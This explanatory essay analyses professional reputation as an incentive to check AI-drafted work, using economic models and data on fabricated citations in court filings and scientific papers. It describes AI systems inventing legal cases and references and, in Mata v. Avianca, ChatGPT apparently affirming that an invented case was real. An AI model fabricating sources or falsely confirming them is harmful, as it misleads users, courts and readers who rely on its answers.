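# Professional reputation as a safeguard on the use of AI

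## Working out whether the signer has enough reason to check

A lawyer who signs a brief (a written argument to a court), a doctor who approves a medical note and a journalist whose byline appears on a story all put their professional reputation behind the work, even if an AI system produced part of it. Fear of losing that reputation gives them a reason to check what the AI wrote. Whether the reason is strong enough depends on what they stand to lose, how likely an error is to come to light and how much work the checking takes.

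Economists first studied reputation as a reason for sellers to deliver quality that no contract could enforce. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) considers a seller whose buyers can respond to bad work only by no longer buying. A seller who cheats gains once but loses future sales, which deters cheating only if those sales would have been profitable. They wouldn't be if competition had pushed the price down to cost. To deter cheating, the price must be far enough above the costs the seller could salvage by quitting that the lost future profits, discounted to today, outweigh the one-off gain.

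Suppose a lawyer's good reputation brings in $2,000 a year more than the lawyer could earn without it. If that extra income continues forever, its present value at a discount rate of 10% is $2,000 / 0.10 = $20,000. If cheating would certainly end that income, the lawyer would lose money by taking a shortcut that saves $1,000 but gain by taking one that saves $25,000.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived a similar premium for markets where buyers cannot see quality before they pay. High-quality goods in these markets sell above cost, and the margin both deters sellers from cutting quality and repays them for building a reputation. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, had earlier concluded that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good work only after a delay, and that a seller who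 sets quality once and for all chooses a lower level than it would if buyers were fully informed.

This safeguard depends on clients paying a professional more than the work costs. A client who negotiates the fee down to cost also removes the premium the professional would be afraid to lose. If AI drafting makes routine paperwork cheaper and fees fall, that premium will probably shrink too.

Many professionals draw a salary, so no price premium rides directly on their work. Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model, in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), covers them. The employer cannot see a worker's ability or effort, only results, and pays each period according to the output it expects. Good results today raise the estimate of ability and so tomorrow's wage, which gives the worker a reason to try hard with no bonus in the contract. Career motives can also do harm, when the results that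 build the worker's name differ from the results the employer needs. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, later fixed some errors in the mathematics; the results stayed qualitatively the same.)

In the simplest version of the model, each new result counts for less as the record grows. If the market's initial guess about ability weighs as much as one result, the first result makes up half of the estimate and the thirtieth about 3%. Any one brief therefore matters more to a junior associate's reputation than to that of a partner with decades of good briefs. An invented citation may be an exception, because observers are likely to treat it as evidence about honesty or care rather than as another noisy measure of skill.

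### The checking condition

For a single signed document the theory comes down to one comparison. The signer is the person whose signature, licence or byline stands behind the work, whoever or whatever produced it. Let e be the chance that the AI's draft contains a serious error. Let d be the chance of exposure if it does, meaning that someone discovers the error and publicly traces it to the signer. L is the reputational stake, everything the signer would lose on exposure in standing, clients and career, and c is the cost of checking. A signer who looks only to their own interest checks when

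e × d × L > c

In this illustrative example, verifying a brief takes $1,000 of a lawyer's time. The drafting tool puts a serious error into one brief in five (e = 0.2), half of these errors are discovered (d = 0.5), and each discovery costs the lawyer $20,000. Signing a brief without checking it therefore has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $2,000, twice the cost of checking. The lawyer therefore checks, and if checking catches nearly every error, almost no faulty briefs go out.

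Now the firm buys a better model that errs in one brief in twenty (e = 0.05). The expected loss drops to $500, and the lawyer stops checking. Out of every 1,000 briefs, about 50 go out with errors, where almost none did before. For the threat alone to make the lawyer check again, the loss on exposure has to rise above $40,000.

The lawyer's choice looks less reckless over many briefs. With the better model, exposure happens about once in every forty unchecked briefs. Over those forty, the lawyer saves $40,000 in checking costs and expects to lose $20,000.

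| Chance of an error in a draft (e) | Expected loss from signing unread | Does the signer check? | Faulty briefs per 1,000 | Loss on exposure needed for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2,000 | yes | almost none | $10,000 |
| 11% | $1,100 | yes | almost none | about $18,200 |
| 9% | $900 | no | 90 | about $22,200 |
| 5% | $500 | no | 50 | $40,000 |
| 1% | $100 | no | 10 | $200,000 |

*Illustrative figures, with c = $1,000, d = 0.5 and L = $20,000 throughout.*

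The break-even error rate is c / (d × L), here 10%. The worst error rate is just below that, because the signer no longer has enough reason to check and the tool still gets nearly one brief in ten wrong. Improving the tool further reduces the number of faulty briefs, but even at a 1% error rate, more of them go out than when a careful reader checked a poor tool's work.

Whether that matters depends on how much a fault harms other people as well as the signer. Suppose a faulty brief does $15,000 of damage to everyone concerned. At a 5% error rate, checking prevents $750 of expected harm for $1,000 of work, so skipping it is sensible. If the damage is $30,000, checking prevents $1,500 of expected harm and ought to happen, but the lawyer still skips it because they expect to lose only $10,000 per fault (d × L). Reputation works as a safeguard when the signer's expected loss per fault roughly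 matches the total harm per fault. In professional work the harm is often much larger than the signer's loss, because a client can lose a case, or a patient a kidney, over a mistake that embarrasses the signer for a month.

The simple condition leaves out the cost of fixing the errors that checking finds. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who has to redo the task after detecting an AI mistake, so the cost of redoing it is subtracted from the stake. If repairing a faulty brief costs the lawyer $2,000, the condition becomes e × ($10,000 − $2,000) > $1,000, and the break-even error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

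### What better models do to the incentive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, described the underlying problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li generalised it in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). In their model, a worker receives an AI output that is wrong with probability p and decides how hard to look for mistakes. The employer sees only whether the final output is correct. Effort improves the output only when the AI is wrong, so a reward R for each correct answer motivates the worker in proportion to R × p. If p halves, R has to double to motivate the same effort. They prove that, under a linear reward, the expected pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

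Yin and colleagues studied more complex payment schemes, allowing for bonuses on overall accuracy, random spot checks and comparison with other workers. They proved that the pay required for a risk-neutral worker still grows without limit as p falls. It grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which is a much slower rate.

Reputation looks like a scheme of the same kind, because clients and judges react to the faults they find and don't see the effort. Since pay in the theorem cannot fall below zero, a worker can lose only what someone has first agreed to pay, which is again Klein and Leffler's premium. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work for managers, concludes that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. It adds that instead of paying for attention, a rational employer might hold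 back the better tool, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

The change can be sudden. Huang and colleagues gave their worker a choice of doing the task by hand, delegating it to the AI and verifying, or delegating it and signing. The payoff is linear in how much the worker delegates, so the best choice is at an extreme, and a tiny difference in checking skill or in the quality of the tool can switch a worker from one option to another. A supervisor watching for a slow decline in care may never see one. In this model, workers who are good at catching errors gain from AI, while poor checkers rationally over-delegate, and a more capable AI can widen the group whose work gets worse. As an illustration, they fitted the model to one clinician in a chest X-ray dataset. The clinician matched the experts completely on 44.7% of 38 cases when working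 alone and on 39.5% with AI help, but spent about a third less time with the AI. One clinician doesn't prove the model, but this trade of accuracy for time is the one it describes.

The cost of checking, c, can also rise or fall. Cutting it below $500 gives the lawyer with the better model as much reason to check as doubling L does, and is usually less harsh. Checking can cost less when errors are predictable. If all the mistakes are in the citations, and looking up only the citations costs $300, the expected loss of $500 again gives the lawyer enough reason to check them.

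*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on governing AI output in high-loss fields, argues, however, that checking may take more work as models improve, because errors become rarer and human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. It adds that using another AI to check doesn't solve the problem, since an accountable person must then verify that AI's work. This objection seems strong for a legal argument or a diagnosis but weak for a citation, which can be looked up in a database. The paper's point about volume is harder to answer. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

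*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this arithmetic with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written drafts against company accounts. The reviewer was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that escaped as 10 hours. Nine lookups covered every line, so full checking was worthwhile when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer looked up more as the error rate it was told rose, though not exactly in the pattern the theory predicted. In a further comparison, 22.5% of errors escaped when it put in less effort, and none escaped otherwise. The difference came entirely from missing lookups, since the reviewer corrected every wrong figure its lookups exposed. This is a very clear case of checking responding to the stakes, but it was a favourable test because the reviewer was an AI told how to weigh its time against errors.

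### Signers with little to lose, and names that fade

The $20,000 stake was calculated as if the lawyer's extra income would continue for ever. If the same lawyer uses the weaker tool, the one that made checking worthwhile, but will retire in eight years, the extra $2,000 a year is worth about $10,700 today. The expected loss from not checking is then about $1,070, only just more than the cost of checking. With seven years left, the stake is about $9,700, and the lawyer stops checking. A newcomer with no clients, or a freelancer who can start again under another name, may have too little at stake for checking to be worthwhile from the first day.

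Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, argued that although career incentives fade with age, an ageing owner who can sell the firm's name has as much reason to work hard as a young one. The sale price gives no such incentive to an employee, or to a solo practitioner whose clients will not stay with a buyer. This is one reason to assess separately how much an institution's name adds to a signer's incentive to check.

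A reputation can also decay because clients cannot monitor the signer's work accurately. A client who loses a case usually cannot tell a careless lawyer from a weak claim. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that under such noisy public monitoring nobody can forever keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be in their interest if everyone knew what sort of person they were. Roughly, a signer with an excellent name can skip a check with little risk, since clients will put one bad result down to luck. So the signer skips some checks, bad results slowly accumulate, and clients eventually learn what the signer is like. The theorem concerns the long run and gives no dates, so a name can stay good for many years, but a reputation for care cannot indefinitely replace a reason to take care.

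Concern for reputation can also push an expert into the wrong action. Ely and Välimäki (2003) showed this in *Bad Reputation* with a model of a car mechanic. Customers fear dishonest mechanics who replace every engine, so an honest mechanic who finds an engine that really needs replacing is tempted to do only a tune-up to avoid looking like a crook. Customers realize this, conclude that even the honest mechanic's advice is useless, and stay away, so the whole benefit of the trade is lost. Similarly, a doctor might override a sound AI recommendation to avoid looking like a rubber stamp. Ely and Välimäki also found that the loss can be avoided when customers have long-run interests too. A hospital that works with the same radiologist every week can tolerate an unwelcome answer, but a one-time client mostly can't.

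### Certainty and severity

Only the product of d and L matters in the condition. A 50% chance of losing $20,000 therefore counts the same as a 10% chance of losing $100,000, since the expected loss is $10,000 in both cases. Durlauf and Nagin set up the same trade-off for crime, holding the product of the chance of capture and the length of the sentence constant to compare the two.

Evidence from criminal justice indicates that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), summarising a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's later chapter, *Deterrence*, makes a narrower claim, that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows. Tyler (2024),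 reviewing the field, ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last, and adds that estimates of risk often, but not always, shape rule-breaking. Severity is a weak deterrent partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to lawyers or doctors. Professionals probably know the penalties of their trade better than burglars do, and most unread AI drafts come from neglect more than from a decision to break a rule. Still, the ranking fits what the reputation models imply about delay, and people who discount a distant prison term would probably discount a distant embarrassment too. This evidence suggests that an institution with a limited budget should spend it on finding errors before making examples of people, whatever penalties courts impose.

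Preferring certainty to severity stops working when errors become rare, because the chance of exposure cannot exceed 1. For the lawyer with the 5% tool, certain exposure raises the expected loss to 0.05 × 1 × $20,000 = $1,000, which only equals the cost of checking. If a tool's error rate is below c / L, a self-interested signer will not read the draft even if every error is sure to be exposed.

Yin and colleagues propose getting round this limit by having the employer plant mistakes in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. The reward for effort then depends on how often mistakes are planted, not on the AI's accuracy, so a finite budget can sustain it however good the model becomes. Suppose the lawyer's firm plants a mistake in one draft in ten, and missing one costs the lawyer $6,000 in bonus pay. This raises the expected loss from not checking from $500 to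 $1,100, which makes checking worthwhile again. Someone else has to plant mistakes that resemble real ones and remove any the lawyer misses before the brief reaches a court, and a solo practitioner has no one to do this.

### Whether signers calculate at all

Lawyers don't multiply three numbers before signing, but people may behave roughly as if they did. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when checking became easier relative to doing the task alone, and also when a correct answer paid more, both of which the condition predicts.

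Financial stakes have only a weak effect, though. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and offered some of them an AI whose answers were nearly always wrong. In their second study (812 people), a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining to answer was free. Among people with the AI, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%, still below the 28% that people without the AI got right with nothing at stake. The paid group still asked the AI on almost five questions out of six, and average confidence stayed above 70 out of 100.

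In a 2026 study using reasoning puzzles, Shaw and Nave found a larger effect when they combined pay with immediate feedback on each answer. Among people who consulted the AI, the rate of rejecting its wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They still accepted well over half of the wrong answers, and the feedback may account for much of the increase, because it showed participants how often the tool was wrong. Concern for reputation gives a signer no such feedback, since mistakes are exposed late, if at all.

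More effort doesn't guarantee a better check, either. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed a fictional disease in computer-generated creatures with the help of an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The group that faced a bigger bonus and a disease described as life-threatening took longer over each diagnosis, yet followed wrong advice more often. The sample was small and made up of laypeople. Participants could download a tutorial on the symptoms but still had to judge each image by eye. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own checking would have shown it to be wrong, may explain part of the result. A lawyer with a case database is better placed to check, but L can at most get the signer to try.

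Haste fits the condition as a rise in c, the cost of checking. The night before a filing deadline, an hour is worth far more than its usual price, and if checking then costs $2,500, the lawyer with the poor tool stops checking too. Shaw and Nave tested a 30-second limit on each puzzle and found that it lowered accuracy generally but did not reliably change how often people followed the AI's wrong answers, which was 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Haste may matter less than one would expect.

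Habit can lower the signer's estimate of e. If a tool errs in one draft in twenty, more than a third of signers will see no error in their first twenty drafts (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), and they may reasonably start to trust it. Once they stop checking, they stop learning about its errors, and only exposure can correct them. Among the ordinary users interviewed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% reported that they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% that they do so selectively and 11% never. One selective checker's rule was "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct", but fabricated citations seldom seem strange. If the 38% do as they report, they are a reminder that some people check out of conscience or pride even when the condition is not met, so the condition underestimates how often they check.

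The worst case is a signer who does not understand the tool. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge what an AI can do and set their effort accordingly. In the model of Huang and colleagues, overrating the AI likewise widens the range of workers whose output gets worse. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case in which lawyers filed authorities that an AI system had invented and a federal court sanctioned them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbot answers, also cites the case. One of the lawyers told the court that he had not thought the chatbot could make up cases. He had even asked it whether one of them was real, and he probably took its yes as confirmation. If a signer believes that e is zero, e × d × L is zero at any L, so a heavier penalty will not make that person check until they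 learn that the tool makes things up.

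## Finding out whether errors come to light: fabricated citations in court and in science

The checking condition depends on d, the chance of exposure, which nobody can measure for most professional work. Fabricated citations offer the best chance of measuring it, because anyone can check whether a cited case or paper exists. Courts and scientific publishers have received large numbers of them since chatbots became popular. Publishers miss most of them. Courts expose some in public, but nobody knows what share.

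### The filing in *Mata v. Avianca*

*Mata v. Avianca* began when a metal serving cart hit a passenger's knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 the airline asked a federal court to dismiss his claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. His lawyer wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. According to the June 2023 sanctions order by the judge, P. Kevin Castel, the lawyer's firm worked mainly in New York's state courts and paid for neither Westlaw nor Lexis, the two main legal databases. The service it did use gave limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then for case law, then for more cases, and ChatGPT made up the cases.

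He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague of more than 25 years signed the filing, under penalty of perjury, on March 1, 2023. The colleague read it for style but did not look up any of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers answered two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the cited cases, and named seven of them. The colleague passed this reply on without reading it to the lawyer who had written the filing, who read it but did nothing. By the end of April he had also searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it, but he told nobody.

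Castel also looked for the cases, and in April he ordered the lawyer who signed the filing to produce copies of nine. The lawyer got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed copies or excerpts of eight, six of which ChatGPT had invented. The plaintiff in *Varghese* changed partway through, and the opinion broke off without a conclusion. Another opinion cited itself as a precedent. The lawyers did not admit where the cases came from until May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's warning.

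The lawyer who used ChatGPT gave two accounts of asking it whether *Varghese* was a real case. His first affidavit implied that he had asked before filing the papers and that ChatGPT had misled him by saying yes. Less than two weeks later, he said that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, and that the same answer had confirmed his suspicions. Castel counted the change in his story as evidence of bad faith.

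Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also required them to write to their client and to each judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He thought the case would have gone very differently if they had admitted the error soon after Avianca's reply. He judged them unlikely to do it again, given the heavy publicity, their evident embarrassment and their clean records. On this view, the loss of reputation had already provided some of the deterrence that a penalty is meant to provide. Castel also thought the penalty was large enough to deter other lawyers.

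The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping in 2023 that publicity about the case would "inoculate a lot of lawyers", an assumption he had since come to see as naive. Lawyers must have had many chances to hear about the case, since other courts had cited the decision 289 times by June 2026, according to the Lexis count given in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### What the count of cases shows

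Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. He leaves out allegations on which no court ruled and doesn't try to track every false citation. The database therefore misses errors that nobody noticed. It also misses many that the signer withdrew in time, since a lawyer who faces an opponent's sanctions motion in US federal court has 21 days to correct the filing without penalty.

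The database held 149 cases in early June 2025, 39 of them new in May (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025). By early April 2026 it had passed 1,200, and Charlotin told a reporter that the rate was still rising and that he had recently logged ten cases from ten courts in a single day (OPB, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). The total was 2,334 by November 23, 2026, but the quarterly counts had begun to fall (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

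| Quarter of 2026 | Cases logged | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth (unfinished) | 117 | about 2.2 |

*Daily rates calculated from the counts, taking the last one to run to November 23.*

Late entries explain part of this fall, and perhaps most of it. Subtracting the four quarters of 2026 from the November total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so the database now shows 1,406 decisions up to the end of March. At the beginning of April, Charlotin had counted only a little over 1,200 of them. The same calculation gives about 1,630 decisions up to May 17, but the database listed 1,455 that day. In the spring, the database was therefore missing some 175 to 200 decisions that courts had already issued.

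Suppose the log was also 175 decisions behind in November, with 100 of the missing decisions dating from October and November and 60 from the third quarter. The fourth quarter's pace would then match the third's as logged, and the third quarter, with its 60 added, would equal the second. The figures are good evidence that the steep growth of 2025 has stopped, but they don't yet establish a fall.

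The number of recorded UK cases has kept rising. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three in February 2025. His list reached 76 on September 3, 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The list includes suspected and disputed cases, and it lags behind the courts because Lee may find a decision well after it was made.

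All these totals are small beside the number of lawsuits. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the legal software company Clio divided the American cases in the database by the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed in the United States since January 2023 and got one documented incident per 41,000 lawsuits. The rate per brief must be higher, because many lawsuits end without anyone writing a brief. Clio's figure also includes only the errors that someone caught. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

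### Lawyers and people without one

Professional reputation can restrain only people who have one to lose, and most people in the database don't. At the start of June 2026, the database held 1,058 American cases. UNC Law Library attributes about 60% of them to people representing themselves and 40% to lawyers. In Lee's British collection, Lee attributes 64% of entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their teams, with the rest mixed or unclear.

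The number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 114 in October 2025 to 239 in February 2026 and about 420 by the start of June (estimated as 40% of the June figure). It nearly quadrupled in eight months, more than two years after *Mata* made the danger widely known. The publicity plainly did not protect the whole profession, though nobody can count the lawyers who checked their citations because they had read about the case.

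Robert's quarterly figures don't separate the two groups, so the slowdown could come from either. More people are going to court without a lawyer. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that their share of filings, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from a long-run level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. That trend would raise the total even if every lawyer became more careful.

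### Better tools or better checking

Charlotin mostly credits the slowdown to better AI models and tools. The use of AI in drafting seems to have kept growing, which supports his explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from near zero in 2022. If AI now drafts more filings while the number of exposed errors has levelled off, there are fewer exposed errors per AI-drafted filing. The estimate of AI drafting is uncertain, however, because one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

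Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found that the rate of false citations did not fall steadily from one ChatGPT model to the next. They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive models, each the default for free users in its day, and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the case at that reference had a different name. Around 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for an early GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the last model tested.

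If errors in citations are independent, a brief with ten citations contains at least one false one about 12% of the time at the lower rate and 49% at the higher. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, which take longer to check.

The two findings can both be right. Liu and colleagues' tests ended in late 2025, before the count levelled off, and covered only one company's free models, while many lawyers use other products. But if Charlotin is right, the slowdown is weak evidence about reputation, because the count would level off in the same way if lawyers checked no more than before but used a tool that made fewer errors.

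### Who gets caught

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford studied which lawyers end up in the database. She read the orders in the 114 American cases involving lawyers that Charlotin had listed by October 9, 2025, and looked up the size of each firm. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50.4% were solo practices, another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two firms had more than a thousand. The plaintiff's side had filed the faulty document in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The rest were bankruptcy, family and other matters that don't fit that division. Only 34 of the orders named the AI tool, and 18 of those named ChatGPT. AI tools sold specifically for legal research also appeared, Westlaw's in six cases and Lexis's in three.

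The study has no base rates, so it does not show that small firms are more careless than large ones. Pfefferkorn did not know how many briefs small firms file, how many of them use AI or how much of that use is ChatGPT. If small practices write 90% of the briefs in the kinds of lawsuit where these errors turn up, their 90% share of the incidents is what we would expect if they were as careful as large firms. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices. The chance that an error comes to light may also differ with firm size. A large firm has staff who can catch a bad citation before the brief is filed, but it also tends to face opponents with the money to check everything.

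Still, the checking condition gives some reason to expect more errors from small firms. Checking is harder for a lawyer with no colleague to read the draft and no subscription to a full database, as it was for the *Mata* lawyers. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and limited support among such lawyers, and notes that many in her sample hadn't understood that the tools could be wrong.

Five lawyers appeared in more than one of her cases, one of them in four within 30 days. Some of the later filings may predate the first order, so the repeats don't prove that exposure had no effect on them.

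### From invented cases to misdescribed ones

Invented cases are easy to catch, as the legal writer Bryan Garner says of *Mata*. Real cases that don't say what the brief claims are harder to catch, and the *Mata* filing had those too. Of the genuine decisions the lawyers cited, Castel found only one that fully supported the point it was cited for, and another that partly did.

Citations of real authorities for something they do not support now make up a large share of the problem. They appeared in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database as of October 2026, according to Demir (2026) in *Commit or Abstain?*. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law, as Calvert (2026) quotes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

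An experiment by Demir suggests why better tools might produce this shift. CaseHOLD is a test built from American court opinions. Each question lists five holdings (statements of what a case decided), and the model has to pick the one a court gave for a case it cited. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, making "none" the correct answer. Six ordinary language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. A tool connected to a database of real cases may stop inventing cases but still give the lawyer the closest one when none fits.

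Software can help to find such errors, but it also raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from real appeal briefs and set AI systems to find them. Their best system, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55%, which also counts false alarms, implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. False alarms would make up an even larger share in practice, because the researchers had put errors into half of the main set of excerpts, far more than a normal brief contains. Someone still has to read the case to check whether a warning is right.

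### Why courts find these errors

In *Mata*, the airline's lawyer was the first to notice the fabricated citations, and this is a common pattern. A party to a lawsuit gains if the other side's argument collapses, and it pays for checking that side's citations. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyer discovered that six cases in the borrower's opening brief did not exist. The borrower's lawyer blamed formatting and went on to cite more nonexistent cases, for a total of 23.

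A judge can then order the signer to produce the case, which no reader of an ordinary report can do. It is usually clear whether the case exists, because anyone can look up a published American decision by its volume and page number. In *Mata*, the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that it had not. Free tools now make the first step easy. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes those from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, which compare citations with court records.

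The result then goes on the public record with the signer's name attached. Lexis and Westlaw put warnings on decisions that discuss invented authority, and Westlaw has added an entry for lawyers' misuse of AI to its subject index. UNC Law Library reports that by early June 2026 Lexis had marked 889 decisions this way and Westlaw 797. Charlotin's count for the United States was 1,058. About two-thirds of Charlotin's American cases come from federal courts, although state courts hear far more lawsuits, so many incidents in state courts probably go unrecorded.

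Each of these checks can fail. An opponent without a lawyer may have no way to check citations, and an unopposed motion has no opponent to check them. If the parties settle, both sides may lose interest in a false citation. Confirming that a case exists doesn't reveal whether it was described correctly. The law librarian who compared the two databases found it chilling that the record shows only people who got caught and whose judge then wrote about it.

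Nobody has measured d, the share of errors that come to light, for legal briefs. In the earlier example, looking up only the citations cost the lawyer $300, the better tool erred in one brief in twenty, and an exposed error cost $20,000. The lawyer therefore has reason to look up the citations if d is more than 30%. That seems a safe assumption for an invented case in a contested lawsuit between two represented parties, but much less safe for a misdescribed case, or for any error in a lawsuit where nobody is checking. To measure d, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of briefs.

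### Science has no opponent

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers that journals have not yet reviewed, and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. They searched for each cited title in large research indexes and then in Google Scholar. Some references failed to match even before chatbots, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase above that earlier level as invented. By August 2025, the invented share was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Assuming the trend held to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

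Most of the affected papers had only a few fabricated citations, scattered among real ones. This is what one would expect if authors took a chatbot's suggestions and looked up only some of them.

A second audit found the same trend but far smaller numbers. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University reported in *The Lancet* that one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The team found 4,046 such references over more than three years, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,000 a month for PubMed Central alone.

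Part of the gap comes from how each team counted. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers. Many invented references probably have neither. Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole rise in unmatched titles to chatbots. Detection errors can also be very large. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew an earlier estimate that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were phantoms, after a re-check of 50 such papers from their source files put the figure at about 0.14%. The total for science is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but both large audits found a steep rise from the middle of 2024.

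The existing safeguards caught few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't set out to check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had unmatched references with the versions later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. If the other 15% had all cost their authors as much as exposure cost the lawyer in the example, the expected loss would be $150, half the cost of looking the references up. The real loss is smaller, because a reference that an editor quietly removes doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

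Scientific papers are as public as court filings, and a reference is as easy to look up as a case, but science has no opposing party who benefits from finding a fake one. Reviewers gain nothing by looking up forty titles. Researchers named in invented references have little reason to complain, because they receive a citation. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference named a real researcher, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references.

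In science, no one cleans up fabricated citations the way the legal databases do. Castel attached a copy of the fabricated *Varghese* opinion to the *Mata* order, and Westlaw and Lexis both initially included its text with working links. Within days they replaced the text with an image, and only one other court has cited it since, as a warning. Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent papers because other papers cite them, so a researcher who checks a fabricated reference there may find what looks like confirmation.

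Zhao and colleagues also looked at who signs the affected papers and, unlike Pfefferkorn, compared them with papers from the same field and time. The last author, usually the senior one, had published 62% fewer earlier papers than their counterparts on arXiv and 73% fewer on SSRN, but only 27% fewer in PubMed Central. On SSRN about half had published nothing before. Solo authors and small teams had much higher rates of fabricated citations than large teams. The same authors have since greatly increased their output, on SSRN to about three times its former level relative to the comparison group. Newcomers know the literature less well, so it is harder for them to spot a title that doesn't exist, and they have less reputation to lose. Prestige gave limited protection. Journals in the top tenth by impact had clearly lower rates and those in the bottom tenth clearly higher ones, with no steady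 pattern in between.

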